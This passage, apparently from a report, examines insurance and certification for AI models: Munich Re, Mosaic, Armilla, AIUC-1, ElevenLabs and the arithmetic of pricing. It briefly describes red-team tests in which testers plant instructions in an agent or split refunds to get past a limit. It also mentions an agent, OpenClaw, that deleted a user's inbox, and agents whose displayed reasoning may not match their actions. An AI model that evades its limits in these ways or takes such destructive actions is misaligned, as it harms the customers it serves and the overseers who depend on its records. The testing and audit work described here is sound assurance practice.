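The plain failure rate is 49 ÷ 999, or 4.9%. Adding one to each number counts the next house as a failure, which makes the estimate slightly cautious. This adjustment matters more in small samples. With 19 houses and no failures, the plain rate is zero, but the method gives 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

If the bank tolerates an error of 10% instead of a fixed sum, the permitted error in dollars differs from house to house. The method then calculates a failure rate for each house in a second sample and averages the rates. The bank doesn't need to know the sale prices in that sample.

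Singh and colleagues prove that the estimate is, on average, no lower than the true failure rate, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Any one sample of houses can still give a figure that is too low. A later paper, *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024), extends the approach to models that sort cases into categories, such as fraudulent and honest transactions.

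The method can also allow for a change in the mix of cases. If the bank begins to lend mostly on flats, it can give the flats in its sample more weight. But the method assumes the relationship between a property's features and its price stays the same. If the market falls by 15%, identical houses sell for less, and reweighting the old sales won't fix the estimate.

Munich Re's insurance claims suggest that this assumption sometimes fails in practice. Berger describes one claim in which a fraud model happened to receive more difficult cases than it had in training. In another, the relationship between the data and the outcomes changed, and the client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance. Bärnreuther describes a fraud model that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. During the Covid lockdowns, honest customers started making such bookings too.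 The model's errors increased faster than its developers could retrain it, and the insurance paid several small losses.

Berger said that no loss had come from a mistake by a client's data scientists. That depends on what counts as a mistake, since a team that takes months to correct a model may have monitored it badly. An insurer could therefore learn as much from reviewing the team's monitoring before the policy starts as from measuring the error rate more precisely.

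### A mortgage model and the Mosaic policy

Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a regional bank that wants to replace its property valuers with its own AI models. If a model values a house too highly, the bank may lend more than it can recover by selling the house. The bank's professional indemnity insurance had covered overvaluations by human valuers. Munich Re reviews the model and agrees to pay for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Munich Re doesn't name the bank or give any figures, so the case may be only an illustration.

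Comparing the model with a human valuer makes sense, since the bank would otherwise use one. The comparison is difficult for a single house, though, because nobody knows what the valuer would have said. The bank could ask valuers to assess a random sample of the same houses without seeing the model's answers. That would show how large human errors usually are, and the policy could pay only for larger model errors.

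Cover for models that decide who gets a mortgage raises a similar difficulty. US lenders are exploring cover for "excess" defaults caused by a model's errors, but not for those caused by a recession, according to a summary of a Financial Times report on the web page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. An insurer would need a credible forecast of how many borrowers would have defaulted without those errors.

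In February 2026 the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic launched a policy with Munich Re for companies that sell AI. The policy relies on a number that both sides write down in advance. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* gives the maximum cover as €15 million, while Souter (2026), in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, gives it as $15 million. Mosaic requires records that compare the model's past predictions with actual outcomes, to judge whether the vendor's promise is realistic.

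Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gives three examples of a promised threshold in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The threshold could be that a property model's estimates fall within 10% of the final sale price, that a quality-control system finds 95% of defects, or that a fraud detector catches 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Suppose a shop using the fraud detector has 5,000 attempted frauds in a year. The guarantee allows 100 misses, but the detector misses 150. If the vendor promised in its contract to pay $400 for each miss beyond the limit, it owes the shop $20,000. The insurer reimburses the vendor, less any part of the loss the vendor has agreed to bear.

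Mosaic describes the triggers as "parametric-style". The Geneva Association defines a parametric trigger as one that pays a preset amount when a specific failure occurs. A purely parametric policy might pay $1 million whenever detection fell below 98%, even if the missed frauds cost the shop very little. Payment under Mosaic's policy also depends on a measurement, but the policy covers what the vendor owes under its guarantee rather than a preset amount. The parties can still disagree about the measurement, but they don't have to argue about who was at fault.

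### Known answers and open-ended text

Fraud and valuation models suit this kind of insurance because ordinary business often reveals the right answer, such as when a cardholder disputes a payment or a buyer pays a price for a house. There are many of these answers, and they come from someone other than the vendor.

Even here the records have gaps. If a fraud detector blocks a purchase, the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest, and a refinanced house has no new sale price. A guarantee that covers only one kind of error can also be met by a useless system. A detector that flags every transaction will catch 100% of frauds, so the contract also needs a limit on false alarms.

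The banking agent's answers are harder to grade. Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* acknowledges that generated text often has no single correct version and that people may not notice an invented statement until later. It also warns that a model can be good at one task and bad at another, so an insurer can't use one threshold for every task.

The white paper proposes that the developer and the insurer narrow the problem by choosing one task, limiting the topics and format of the questions, and defining exactly what counts as false or harmful. They would then test the system on a representative sample of questions. The next step, as Berger explained in Business Insurance's *AI risks measurable, often insurable* (2024), is to analyse a set of the tool's answers to find its rate of "hallucinations", or false statements presented as true.

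This could work for the bank's questions about fees, because the fee schedule supplies the right answers. But a person or another AI model still has to mark thousands of conversations, and if the agent rarely fails, marking errors can outnumber its real failures. Suppose the agent gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of conversations and the markers wrongly fail 1% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. If the guarantee allows 1%, the agent will appear to have breached it even though its true error rate is within the limit.

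The white paper also suggests comparing answers by their encoded representations, which are roughly lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. This allows for different wordings of the same answer. But "the fee is $15" and "the fee is $50" may have similar representations, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a bank.

The vendor also doesn't control the model it rents. If the underlying model gets worse, or Munich Re expects it to, Munich Re can pause the guarantee, change the threshold or charge more, according to the white paper. This is reasonable for the insurer because it limits accumulation risk, but the vendor's cover may stop just when it becomes useful. The bank should find out whether its guarantee from the vendor would continue during a pause.

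A threshold on the average error rate also gives little protection against a single expensive mistake. The white paper proposes insurance that pays if damage occurs and the model has performed worse than agreed. If the banking agent stays within its permitted error rate but gives one customer ruinous advice, the insurance does not cover the bank's loss. Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes the insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. An agent that can move money or change records can cause rare, large losses, and its mistakes can build on each other over several steps.

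Deliberate attacks make the estimate even harder. To price the risk of leaked personal data, the white paper suggests simulating a large number of attacks and using the share that succeed to estimate how often losses will occur. But the insurer also needs to know how many attempts to expect. If 2% of attacks succeed, ten attempts a year would produce a leak about once every five years, and 10,000 attempts would produce about 200 a year. Attackers will probably also try more often once they find something that works.

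Munich Re nevertheless says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI, and offers cover for hallucinations and copyright infringement. For discrimination, Berger's team turns the risk into an error rate by choosing a measure of fairness. The white paper acknowledges that such measures don't always match the legal definition of discrimination, so a model's owner could still lose in court even if the model passed the agreed test.

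### Armilla's path from tests to liability insurance

Armilla, founded in Canada in 2020, already had a platform for evaluating models when it introduced a warranty on the performance of AI products in September 2023. Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer backed the warranty. Armilla (2023) said at the launch that an assessment could be adapted to each model and took "just a few hours". That is enough time to run many automated tests, but hardly enough to learn how a bank's staff supervise an agent or what the bank's customers ask.

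One early customer, BUDDI AI, sold software that assigns billing codes to patients' medical records. The company promised hospitals that the software would code more than 70% of their charts each month with 95% accuracy. Without the 70% minimum, the software could reach 95% by coding only the easy charts. At a hospital with 10,000 charts a month, it would have to code more than 7,000, and about 350 of those could be wrong without breaking the promise if accuracy is measured by whole charts.

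Armilla developed the warranty and a liability policy in 2023 in a start-up programme run by Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates insure risks. *Armilla AI*, by Lloyd's, describes the company as a coverholder, a firm authorised to issue policies for syndicates. The liability policy went on sale in April 2025. It covers claims by third parties, so it could pay out over a single piece of ruinous advice that an average error rate would hide. Whether it pays also depends on the law, because a customer must first make a claim against the policyholder.

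Armilla's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* says that the company tests a model's accuracy, fairness and resilience, and uses red teaming to look for weaknesses. It also considers data quality and compliance with laws and standards. Armilla uses the results for its warranty and insurance. The document gives no pass mark or number of test cases, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the assessment is.

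Armilla may refuse to cover medical diagnostics because of the size of the possible loss more than the error rate. It backed BUDDI AI, which also works in healthcare, but a wrong billing code usually costs money, while a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. Emerj, however, lists medical diagnostics among the uses that Munich Re insures.

### Pricing without years of claims

Armilla says it can price AI risks accurately without years of claims data. In an interview reported by Thaler in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims*, chief executive Karthik Ramakrishnan says that the company has deployed hundreds of AI systems and tested many of them, and that the results indicate how likely a system is to fail in a particular use and how large the losses could be.

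The first part of this claim is believable. Someone who has tested fifty customer-service agents should have a good idea of the normal error rate and will recognise a bad one. The second part is harder to accept, because tests can't show how often a wrong answer leads to an insurance claim or how much that claim will cost. Armilla must get those figures elsewhere, such as from similar claims against human advisers, or use its own judgement.

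Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, explains that Armilla identifies the specific ways a system could fail and cause a loss, then estimates the likelihood and cost of each. Dawson argues that these estimates must be based on evidence of how the system behaves in use. He gives little weight to past lawsuits because most of them concern older, less capable and less autonomous systems. This objection is fair, but it also applies to Armilla's own records, because tests of a 2023 chatbot provide little evidence about a 2026 agent that can issue refunds.

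Armilla's records are also subject to selection bias. The vendors that asked for a test were probably more confident in their products than the average vendor, or had customers who insisted on a test. As more companies buy insurance, Armilla's applicants may include worse systems than those in its records.

### When the tester also sells the policy

Munich Re pays when a model it has approved fails, so it has a reason to look for faults. Bärnreuther compares its approval to the mark of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, except that Munich Re also puts up money.

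Armilla has less at stake, because it is a managing general agent and other companies carry most of the losses. Those companies can stop backing Armilla if claims are high, which gives it a reason to be careful, but the claims may take several years to arrive. Meanwhile, it can earn money from both assessments and policies. It also advises the companies it assesses on how to fix their weaknesses and offers them a public seal to show to buyers. Armilla therefore has a financial reason not to fail a client that might buy all of these. We don't know whether this has ever changed a result, and advice that removes a fault before launch is useful to everyone.

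An insurer can also make money from a poor model if it charges enough or sets a low enough threshold, so the existence of a policy is weak evidence of quality. The summary of an interview with Michael von Gablenz, who now leads Munich Re's AI insurance team, calls the premium a "soft regulation" signal of a model's quality. That signal is useful to a vendor that knows its own premium, but a buyer normally doesn't see it. The bank would learn more from the guaranteed error rate, the uses it covers and the maximum payment.

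Munich Re tells vendors that insurance can remove the need for a long trial, asking why a customer would run one "when the outcome is insured". The bank still has good reason to run one, because the insurer may have examined the agent with another bank's fees and customers, and the payment may not cover the cost of angry customers or a regulator's investigation. A trial would also help the bank decide whether it wants the agent at all.

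Neither Munich Re nor Armilla appears to publish the number of claims on its AI policies, its loss ratios or a comparison of its test results with later losses. Bertram says the performance cover is backed by claims experience, but Munich Re's public descriptions of that experience consist of a few stories about fraud models. In 2022 Martin Eling, an insurance professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Banham that aiSure was "play money" for a company of Munich Re's size. He expected the company to have enough data for reliable premiums in five or ten years.

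Munich Re could probably publish something useful sooner than Armilla. A performance policy produces a measured result even without a claim, because the parties have to check the model against its threshold. Munich Re could group its policies by the chance of a breach it estimated at the start. If it gave 100 policies a 10% chance each, about ten of the models should have missed their thresholds, though the number could differ by luck or because one event affected several models. If 30 missed them, the tests were probably too optimistic. Armilla would need longer to make the same check on its liability policies, because an error that nobody complains about produces no claim.

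## The AIUC-1 certificate and the ElevenLabs policy

Munich Re and Armilla examine a product for their own underwriting, and a buyer usually sees little of what they find. AIUC, the company behind *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sells a certificate that vendors can show to buyers as well as insurers. The company launched in July 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and a plan to insure agents that met it. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often require a company to take certain steps before it earns a certificate.

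AIUC modelled the standard on SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, which business buyers of software routinely request. SOC 2 doesn't cover failures particular to AI agents, such as inventing a refund policy or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in an email.

### From scope to certificate

If the vendor of the banking agent applies for a certificate, it first has to define the system that AIUC will assess. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess companies against the standard, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as the one that acts most freely or sees the most sensitive data. But the standard does not define an AI agent, as Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor can choose which product to submit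 and which of its tools and data the assessment includes.

The scope also determines which rules apply. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, which are the measures that meet the requirements. Half the controls are mandatory and half are optional, depending on what the agent does. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and promotes it to customers. Other accounts give slightly different totals, probably because AIUC can revise the standard every quarter.

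Some of the standard's optional parts would matter a great deal to a bank. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, and enclosed the version of the standard released that month. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes two requirements as optional: having a way to intervene in an agent's work (C009) and detecting and reviewing high-risk outputs (C007). Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control. A certified banking agent could therefore issue refunds without an employee's approval, and the bank needs the list of controls the vendor selected to know whether approval is required.

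Once the vendor has settled the scope, AIUC's staff collect the vendor's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, look for gaps, and help the vendor close them. For instance, the refund limit might exist only in the agent's written instructions, and a persistent customer could talk the agent out of it. The vendor could fix this by enforcing the limit in the payment software, so that it holds even if a customer persuades the agent.

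AIUC then attacks the live system. It tries to make the agent state false information, leak data, misuse its tools and follow planted instructions. An accredited auditor reviews the test results along with the vendor's other evidence. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says that the auditor assesses the controls and that AIUC itself issues the certificate after reviewing the material.

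Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the software company Intercom, says roughly four to ten. The certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. The auditor reviews all the controls again after a year.

With three months between tests, a vendor that passes a retest on March 1 and switches to a new model on March 2 may not be tested again until June. AIUC advised the FSB that when an agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions or data sources change, the affected parts should be reassessed. AIUC-1 includes a control for recording who approved a change (E004.1), but a signed approval doesn't establish that the agent still quotes fees correctly.

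Limebear says that certification produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, but neither its guide nor Schellman's gives the pass rate an agent needs. In 1,000 tests for false statements, a required rate of 95% would allow 50 failures and a required rate of 99.9% would allow one, so a buyer should ask what rate was required.

### What satisfies the hallucination requirement

Requirement D001 deals with hallucinations. AIUC lists three controls under it: a check that answers rest on source material (D001.1), citations (D001.2) and labels that warn of uncertainty (D001.3). Prediction Guard, which sells software for the first control, quotes the evidence specified in AIUC-1 as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation".

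For example, a customer might ask the bank's agent what a replacement card costs. The agent looks up the fee schedule, which lists $15, but the model drafts an answer of $50. The check could be a second program that compares the draft with the schedule and blocks the answer if they conflict. The agent then tries again or passes the customer to an employee. To satisfy D001.1, the vendor gives the auditor the code for this check or a record of its settings.

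That evidence shows that the check exists, but tidy code doesn't show that it works well. Suppose the agent drafts 10,000 answers about fees and gets 100 wrong. Ten customers receive a wrong fee if the check catches 90% of the errors, and 50 do if it catches half. If the bank raised the fee from $15 to $20 last week without updating the schedule, the check will approve the wrong answer every time, because $15 still matches the schedule.

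Requirement D002 therefore matters more for measuring errors. The copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which predates the July 2026 release, requires outside tests every three months for agents that produce text or speech. As evidence, the vendor needs a report on the risks tested, the methods, the findings and the repairs, with dates for completing the repairs. The vendor must also keep records of the assessor's qualifications and independence. This copy sets no maximum error rate. Going by its wording alone, a vendor could meet the requirement even if the tests found many errors, as long as it followed them up, although AIUC may apply a stricter rule when deciding on the certificate.

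### How other standards treat the same risk

The other well-known AI standards focus less on the individual agent. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The first stage is one or two days of document review and meetings. In the second, typically four to twelve weeks later, auditors check whether the management system works in practice. An auditor might confirm that the vendor logs wrong answers and that managers review the log each month, without testing the agent with a question about a fee.

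The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a companion document on generative AI. One of its suggested actions, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Assess the accuracy, quality, reliability, and authenticity of GAI output*, is to compare a system's output with known facts. Another, *Deploy and document fact-checking techniques to verify the accuracy and veracity*, is to fact-check information from several sources or unknown ones. The first check would catch the outdated $15 fee if the tester had the bank's current prices. But NIST doesn't certify anybody, so the vendor decides how thoroughly to check.

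The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has its own list of AI controls with instructions for auditors. In its guidance for companies that build AI applications, it tells auditors to confirm that audits cover input and output validation, and to follow each problem until the company has fixed it. Under its guidance for customers, the bank should also get an independent assessment of its AI operations, including services it buys from others, at least once a year.

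| Scheme | What it examines | How it deals with wrong answers | What the buyer can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent and its safeguards | A check against source material, plus outside tests every three months | Certificate valid for 12 months, audit report and latest retest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | The company manages the risk by its own methods | Certificate on a three-year cycle, with yearly checks |
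| NIST framework | Whatever the company chooses to examine | Comparison with known facts, and fact-checking | The company's own records, since NIST issues no certificate |
| Cloud Security Alliance controls | Controls at AI companies and their customers | Audits of output validation and of repairs | An independent assessment at least once a year |

AIUC-1 covers the most relevant questions for the banking agent, but ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger rules about who may audit, since the companies that certify against it have their own standard to follow. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing among its contents. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself accredits the auditors.

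### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it had insured its AI voice agents on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate. Companies use its platform, ElevenAgents, to build agents that answer calls, make sales and book appointments. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. It says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust enough for business use, but it doesn't report how many they passed, so an insurer can't calculate a failure rate from these figures.

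It is also unclear what AIUC tested. ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million agents, which is over 500 agents for every test. AIUC must have tested the platform or a sample of agents, but each customer adds its own instructions, data and tools. The certificate doesn't automatically extend to customers' agents. ElevenLabs tells customers that the platform gets them "up to 75%" of the way to a certificate of their own. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, obtained one for a voice agent in four weeks, and Limebear reports that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time.

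AIUC similarly wrote to the FSB that a provider's certificate can inform a buyer's checks but doesn't by itself show that a particular use of the system is properly set up and controlled. A company that builds an agent on ElevenLabs' platform should therefore treat ElevenLabs' certificate as evidence about the platform.

Few details of the insurance policy are public. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says the policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage and is backed by traditional insurers. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. Neither source names the insurers or gives the premium, the limit, the exclusions or the share of a loss that the policyholder bears.

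It is also unclear whom the policy protects. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Suppose an airline's voice agent promises a passenger a refund the airline doesn't offer, and the passenger sues the airline. If the policy insures the airline, the insurer could pay the claim directly. If it insures only ElevenLabs, the airline would first need a valid claim against ElevenLabs, which the contract between the two companies might rule out.

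The policy's limit matters because many agents share one platform. Armilla's published limits for a similar product are up to $25 million in total per policyholder and $5 million per model. If the ElevenLabs policy had a $5 million limit for the platform and one faulty update caused losses at 10,000 agents, the policy would pay an average of at most $500 per agent.

The "world's first" in TBPN Digest's headline is an overstatement. Munich Re had been insuring AI models since 2018. Armilla's liability insurance went on sale in April 2025 and covered legal claims over chatbot errors and hallucinations, as March (2025) reported in *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond*. In the text of its announcement, ElevenLabs claims only to be the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*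 reports even this as something the company "is claiming". The claim may well be true, but AIUC-1 was less than a year old, so other companies had had little time to get such a policy.

### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, tests the result and issues the certificate. It also sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails a vendor, it may lose a customer for both certification and insurance. If it writes a stricter standard, fewer vendors will apply.

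Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies. Underwriters Laboratories also takes money from the manufacturers whose products it tests but, unlike AIUC, doesn't sell insurance to the companies it assesses.

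AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance makes them more careful, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This would be a good answer if AIUC paid a large part of each claim. But other insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and AIUC's share, if any, is not public. If that share is small, AIUC's incentives are much like Armilla's.

AIUC told the FSB in its submission that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of outside assurance, but its statement of interest described only the standard, the tests and the certificate, not the insurance. AIUC also said that certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgement, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". This could happen if most vendors used AIUC-1.

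Separate auditors provide some protection. Schellman says it does no consulting for the companies it assesses under AIUC-1. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar service from the British Standards Institution (BSI), a much older certifier, that combines attack tests with an audit. Sensiba, another audit firm, describes working more closely with clients, with an accredited auditor helping them gather evidence and identify gaps throughout the process. Auditors find it harder to reject evidence the more they have helped to assemble it.

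The vendor chooses the auditor, and Zeltser warns that firms competing for repeat business may examine evidence less closely, as he thinks has happened with SOC 2. Auditors also need AIUC's accreditation, which gives them a reason to limit their criticism of its tests.

The bigger gap is that AIUC runs the tests the auditor reviews. An auditor can confirm that AIUC produced a report and that the vendor fixed what AIUC found, but may be unable to tell whether AIUC chose easy attacks or graded the results leniently. AIUC could reduce this problem by letting the auditor repeat a random sample of the tests and add some of its own. It could also publish the failure rates of certified agents alongside their later insurance claims.

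### What belongs in the evidence file

A certificate gives the bank a yes or no, but the evidence behind it is more useful. AIUC's submission to the FSB lists what such a file might contain, including the system's configuration, test methods, acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and expiry dates. It leaves out who may rely on the file, the question that Chubb expects people to fight over after a loss. For the banking agent, a usable file would contain at least the following:

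| Item | What the bank should find |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The model version, instructions, fee schedule, filters, tools and refund limit at the time of the tests |
| Access | Whether the evaluator used the live agent or a copy, which tools were switched on, and whether the evaluator could read the logs |
| Test selection | Who chose the tests, how many addressed each risk, and what counted as a pass |
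| Failures | Every failure and its severity, including failures before the repairs |
| Repairs | What the vendor changed, and the results of new tests aimed at the same weakness |
| Expiry | The test dates, the end date, and the changes that require a new test |
| Reliance | Whether the bank and its insurer may rely on the report, and up to what amount |

AIUC illustrates the idea with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor supplies the settings that control which tools the agent can use (D003.1), its transaction limits (D003.2) and the records of its tool calls (D003.3). An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority (D004.1).

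Suppose the banking agent has a refund limit of $100 and testers make 400 attempts to get more. The payment software blocks every refund above $100, but three testers obtain $180 by asking for $90 twice. The vendor adds a daily limit for each customer, and the agent passes the next round. The certificate would look the same whether or not this had happened, but a bank that read the full file would know to ask about other ways round the limit, such as asking for $90 on two consecutive days. The file would also show whether the testers tried anything new in the second round or only repeated the attack the vendor had already blocked.

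AIUC recommends that files include records of what the agent did rather than the reasoning it displayed, because the two may not match. For a disputed refund, the bank needs the customer's request, the account data the agent read, the payment command it sent and the name of anyone who approved it.

### Using the certificate in vendor review

Suppose the bank is considering Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, and Intercom offers an AIUC-1 certificate. The bank wants Fin to issue refunds and answer questions about fees. Intercom's guide lists the usual risks of such work: leaked data, hallucinations, planted instructions, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and failure to pass a customer to a person when needed.

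The bank should first compare the certified system with the one it would use. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the auditor assessed a version that could only answer questions, the certificate provides no evidence about a version that can issue refunds, even though both have the same name. A certificate for a text agent would also leave out the voice-specific tests the bank would need if it put the agent on its phone line.

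The bank should then ask for the latest quarterly test report, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser also tells buyers to examine the tests behind the safety and society requirements, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, gives the example of two society requirements that call for the model developer's own documents about tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meeting these requirements mainly shows that the vendor collected the documents, though a bank has less reason to worry about these risks than about wrong fees.

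Many vendors will answer these questions from a prepared file. SafeBase (2026) promotes software, with AIUC-1 built in, that helps vendors draft replies to buyers' questionnaires and turns compliance work into a "sales-cycle asset". The replies will probably be quick and well written, but the bank still needs the audit report. It should also test the agent on a few hundred questions from its own call records, since Intercom's tests can't have included the bank's current fee schedule.

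After the bank signs, the contract can require Intercom to notify the bank before changing the model or the agent's tools, and to retest the affected functions before the change reaches customers. Intercom would also send the bank each quarterly report, including failures, and state that the bank may rely on it. The bank could suspend refunds if the certificate lapsed or a serious failure remained unfixed.

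If the bank is buying partly because of Intercom's insurance, it should read the policy itself and check whether the bank is an insured party. It should also find out how much of the policy's limit other customers' claims could use up before its own claim arrived. Intercom may refuse some of these terms, especially for a small bank. The bank could then still use Fin for questions about fees and leave the refund tool switched off.

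## From test results to a premium: a worked example

An outside test gives the insurer a count of failures, which the insurer has to convert into dollars. The example is again the banking agent. We assume that it handles one million conversations a year and that an evaluator has run it through 5,000 realistic ones. A failure is an answer or action wrong enough to cost somebody money. All the agent's figures, in this table and below, are illustrative, and a real insurer would have to replace them.

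| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1,000,000 |
| Test conversations | 5,000 |
| Failures in the tests | 10 |
| Failures that become paid claims | 1 in 500 |
| Average cost of a claim | $20,000 |

### Ten failures in 5,000 conversations

Ten failures in 5,000 conversations is a rate of 0.2%, which means 2,000 failures a year. If one in 500 becomes a claim, the insurer should expect four claims:

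expected loss = conversations × failure rate × claims per failure × cost per claim

= 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 × $20,000 = $80,000

The evaluator may have drawn an unusually easy or hard set of conversations. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this, runs from about 0.10% to 0.37%. If the true failure rate were at the lower limit, an evaluator would find ten or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, ten or fewer would be just as rare. If many evaluators repeated the test and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In dollars, the interval runs from about $38,000 to $147,000.

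That range accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the conversations are independent, that the test has the same mix of questions as the bank's customers ask, and that every answer was graded correctly. The range is also for the long-run average number of claims. Even if that average is four a year, the agent will have eight or more in about one year in 20.

### How many failures become claims

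The test provides no evidence for the figure of one claim per 500 failures. The insurer pays for a wrong answer only if a customer notices it, complains, and has a loss that the policy covers. The insurer might guess that one customer in ten notices, that one in ten of those complains, and that one complaint in five ends in a payment. Multiplying these gives one in 500.

The expected loss is $640,000 if each of the three guesses is half the true figure, and $10,000 if each is double. That is a 64-fold range, while sampling error produced a range of less than fourfold. Paying for 50,000 test conversations instead of 5,000 would therefore barely improve the insurer's estimate of the expected loss.

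Real claims would help much more. If the agent had four claims in its first year, the 95% interval for its average would run from about one to ten a year. The insurer could then use this agent's ratio of claims to failures to estimate claims for similar agents with different failure rates.

It would have to choose those agents carefully, because the ratio depends on the customer as well as the software. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. In the paper's simulated portfolio, a flat price per product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little. The researchers generated those losses from their own rules, so the figures illustrate what mispricing could look like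 but don't measure how much of it exists.

Some failures also leave too little evidence for a claim. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li notes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent did and why. A customer who can't prove what the bank's agent told her may never be paid. That lowers the number of claims without making the agent safer.

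### No failures in 5,000 conversations

Now assume that the evaluator found no failures at all. The true rate is still probably above zero, and the usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent conversations, then:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 5,000 conversations it gives an upper limit of 0.06%, or 600 failures a year and an expected loss of $24,000. An insurer would usually charge too much if it used this upper limit, and nothing if it used a rate of zero. Munich Re's research uses a method that adds one extra case and counts it as a failure, which gives 1 ÷ 5,001, or 0.02%, and an expected loss of $8,000.

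A test that finds no failures is weak evidence that rare ones don't exist. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 61% chance of passing 5,000 without a failure. At the bank, that system would fail 100 customers a year. The evaluator would need to test about 30,000 conversations to have less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. For a system that fails once in 100 trials, 299 conversations are enough. Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, which appears to belong to a security-testing company, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

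### Fifty questions, each asked a hundred ways

Evaluators seldom write 5,000 separate conversations. They may write 50 and have a program produce 100 variants of each, with different names, amounts and wording. If the agent handles one question about replacement cards correctly, it will probably handle the other 99 versions too, so the test contains less information than its size implies. Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

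design effect = 1 + (variants per family − 1) × correlation

effective sample = conversations ÷ design effect

The correlation is 0 if variants in a family are no more alike than unrelated questions, and 1 if the agent always gets a whole family right or wrong. At 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the 5,000 conversations provide about as much information as 240 independent ones. The upper limit after a test with no failures rises to about 1.2%. At that rate, there would be 12,000 failures a year and an expected loss of $480,000, 20 times the figure for independent conversations.

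Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the formula for a clean test is only a shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. For the same test, this model gives a limit of about 0.44%, or $176,000. The shortcut's limit is too high here because a family with a high failure rate would almost certainly produce at least one failure in 100 variants. But the beta-binomial model assumes a particular pattern of differences between families, and a test with no failures can't confirm that pattern.

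The right correlation is also uncertain. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured about 0.74 among variants of the same school maths question but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which put 120 prompts to language models 20 times each, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. The choice of correlation changes the limit for the banking agent a great deal:

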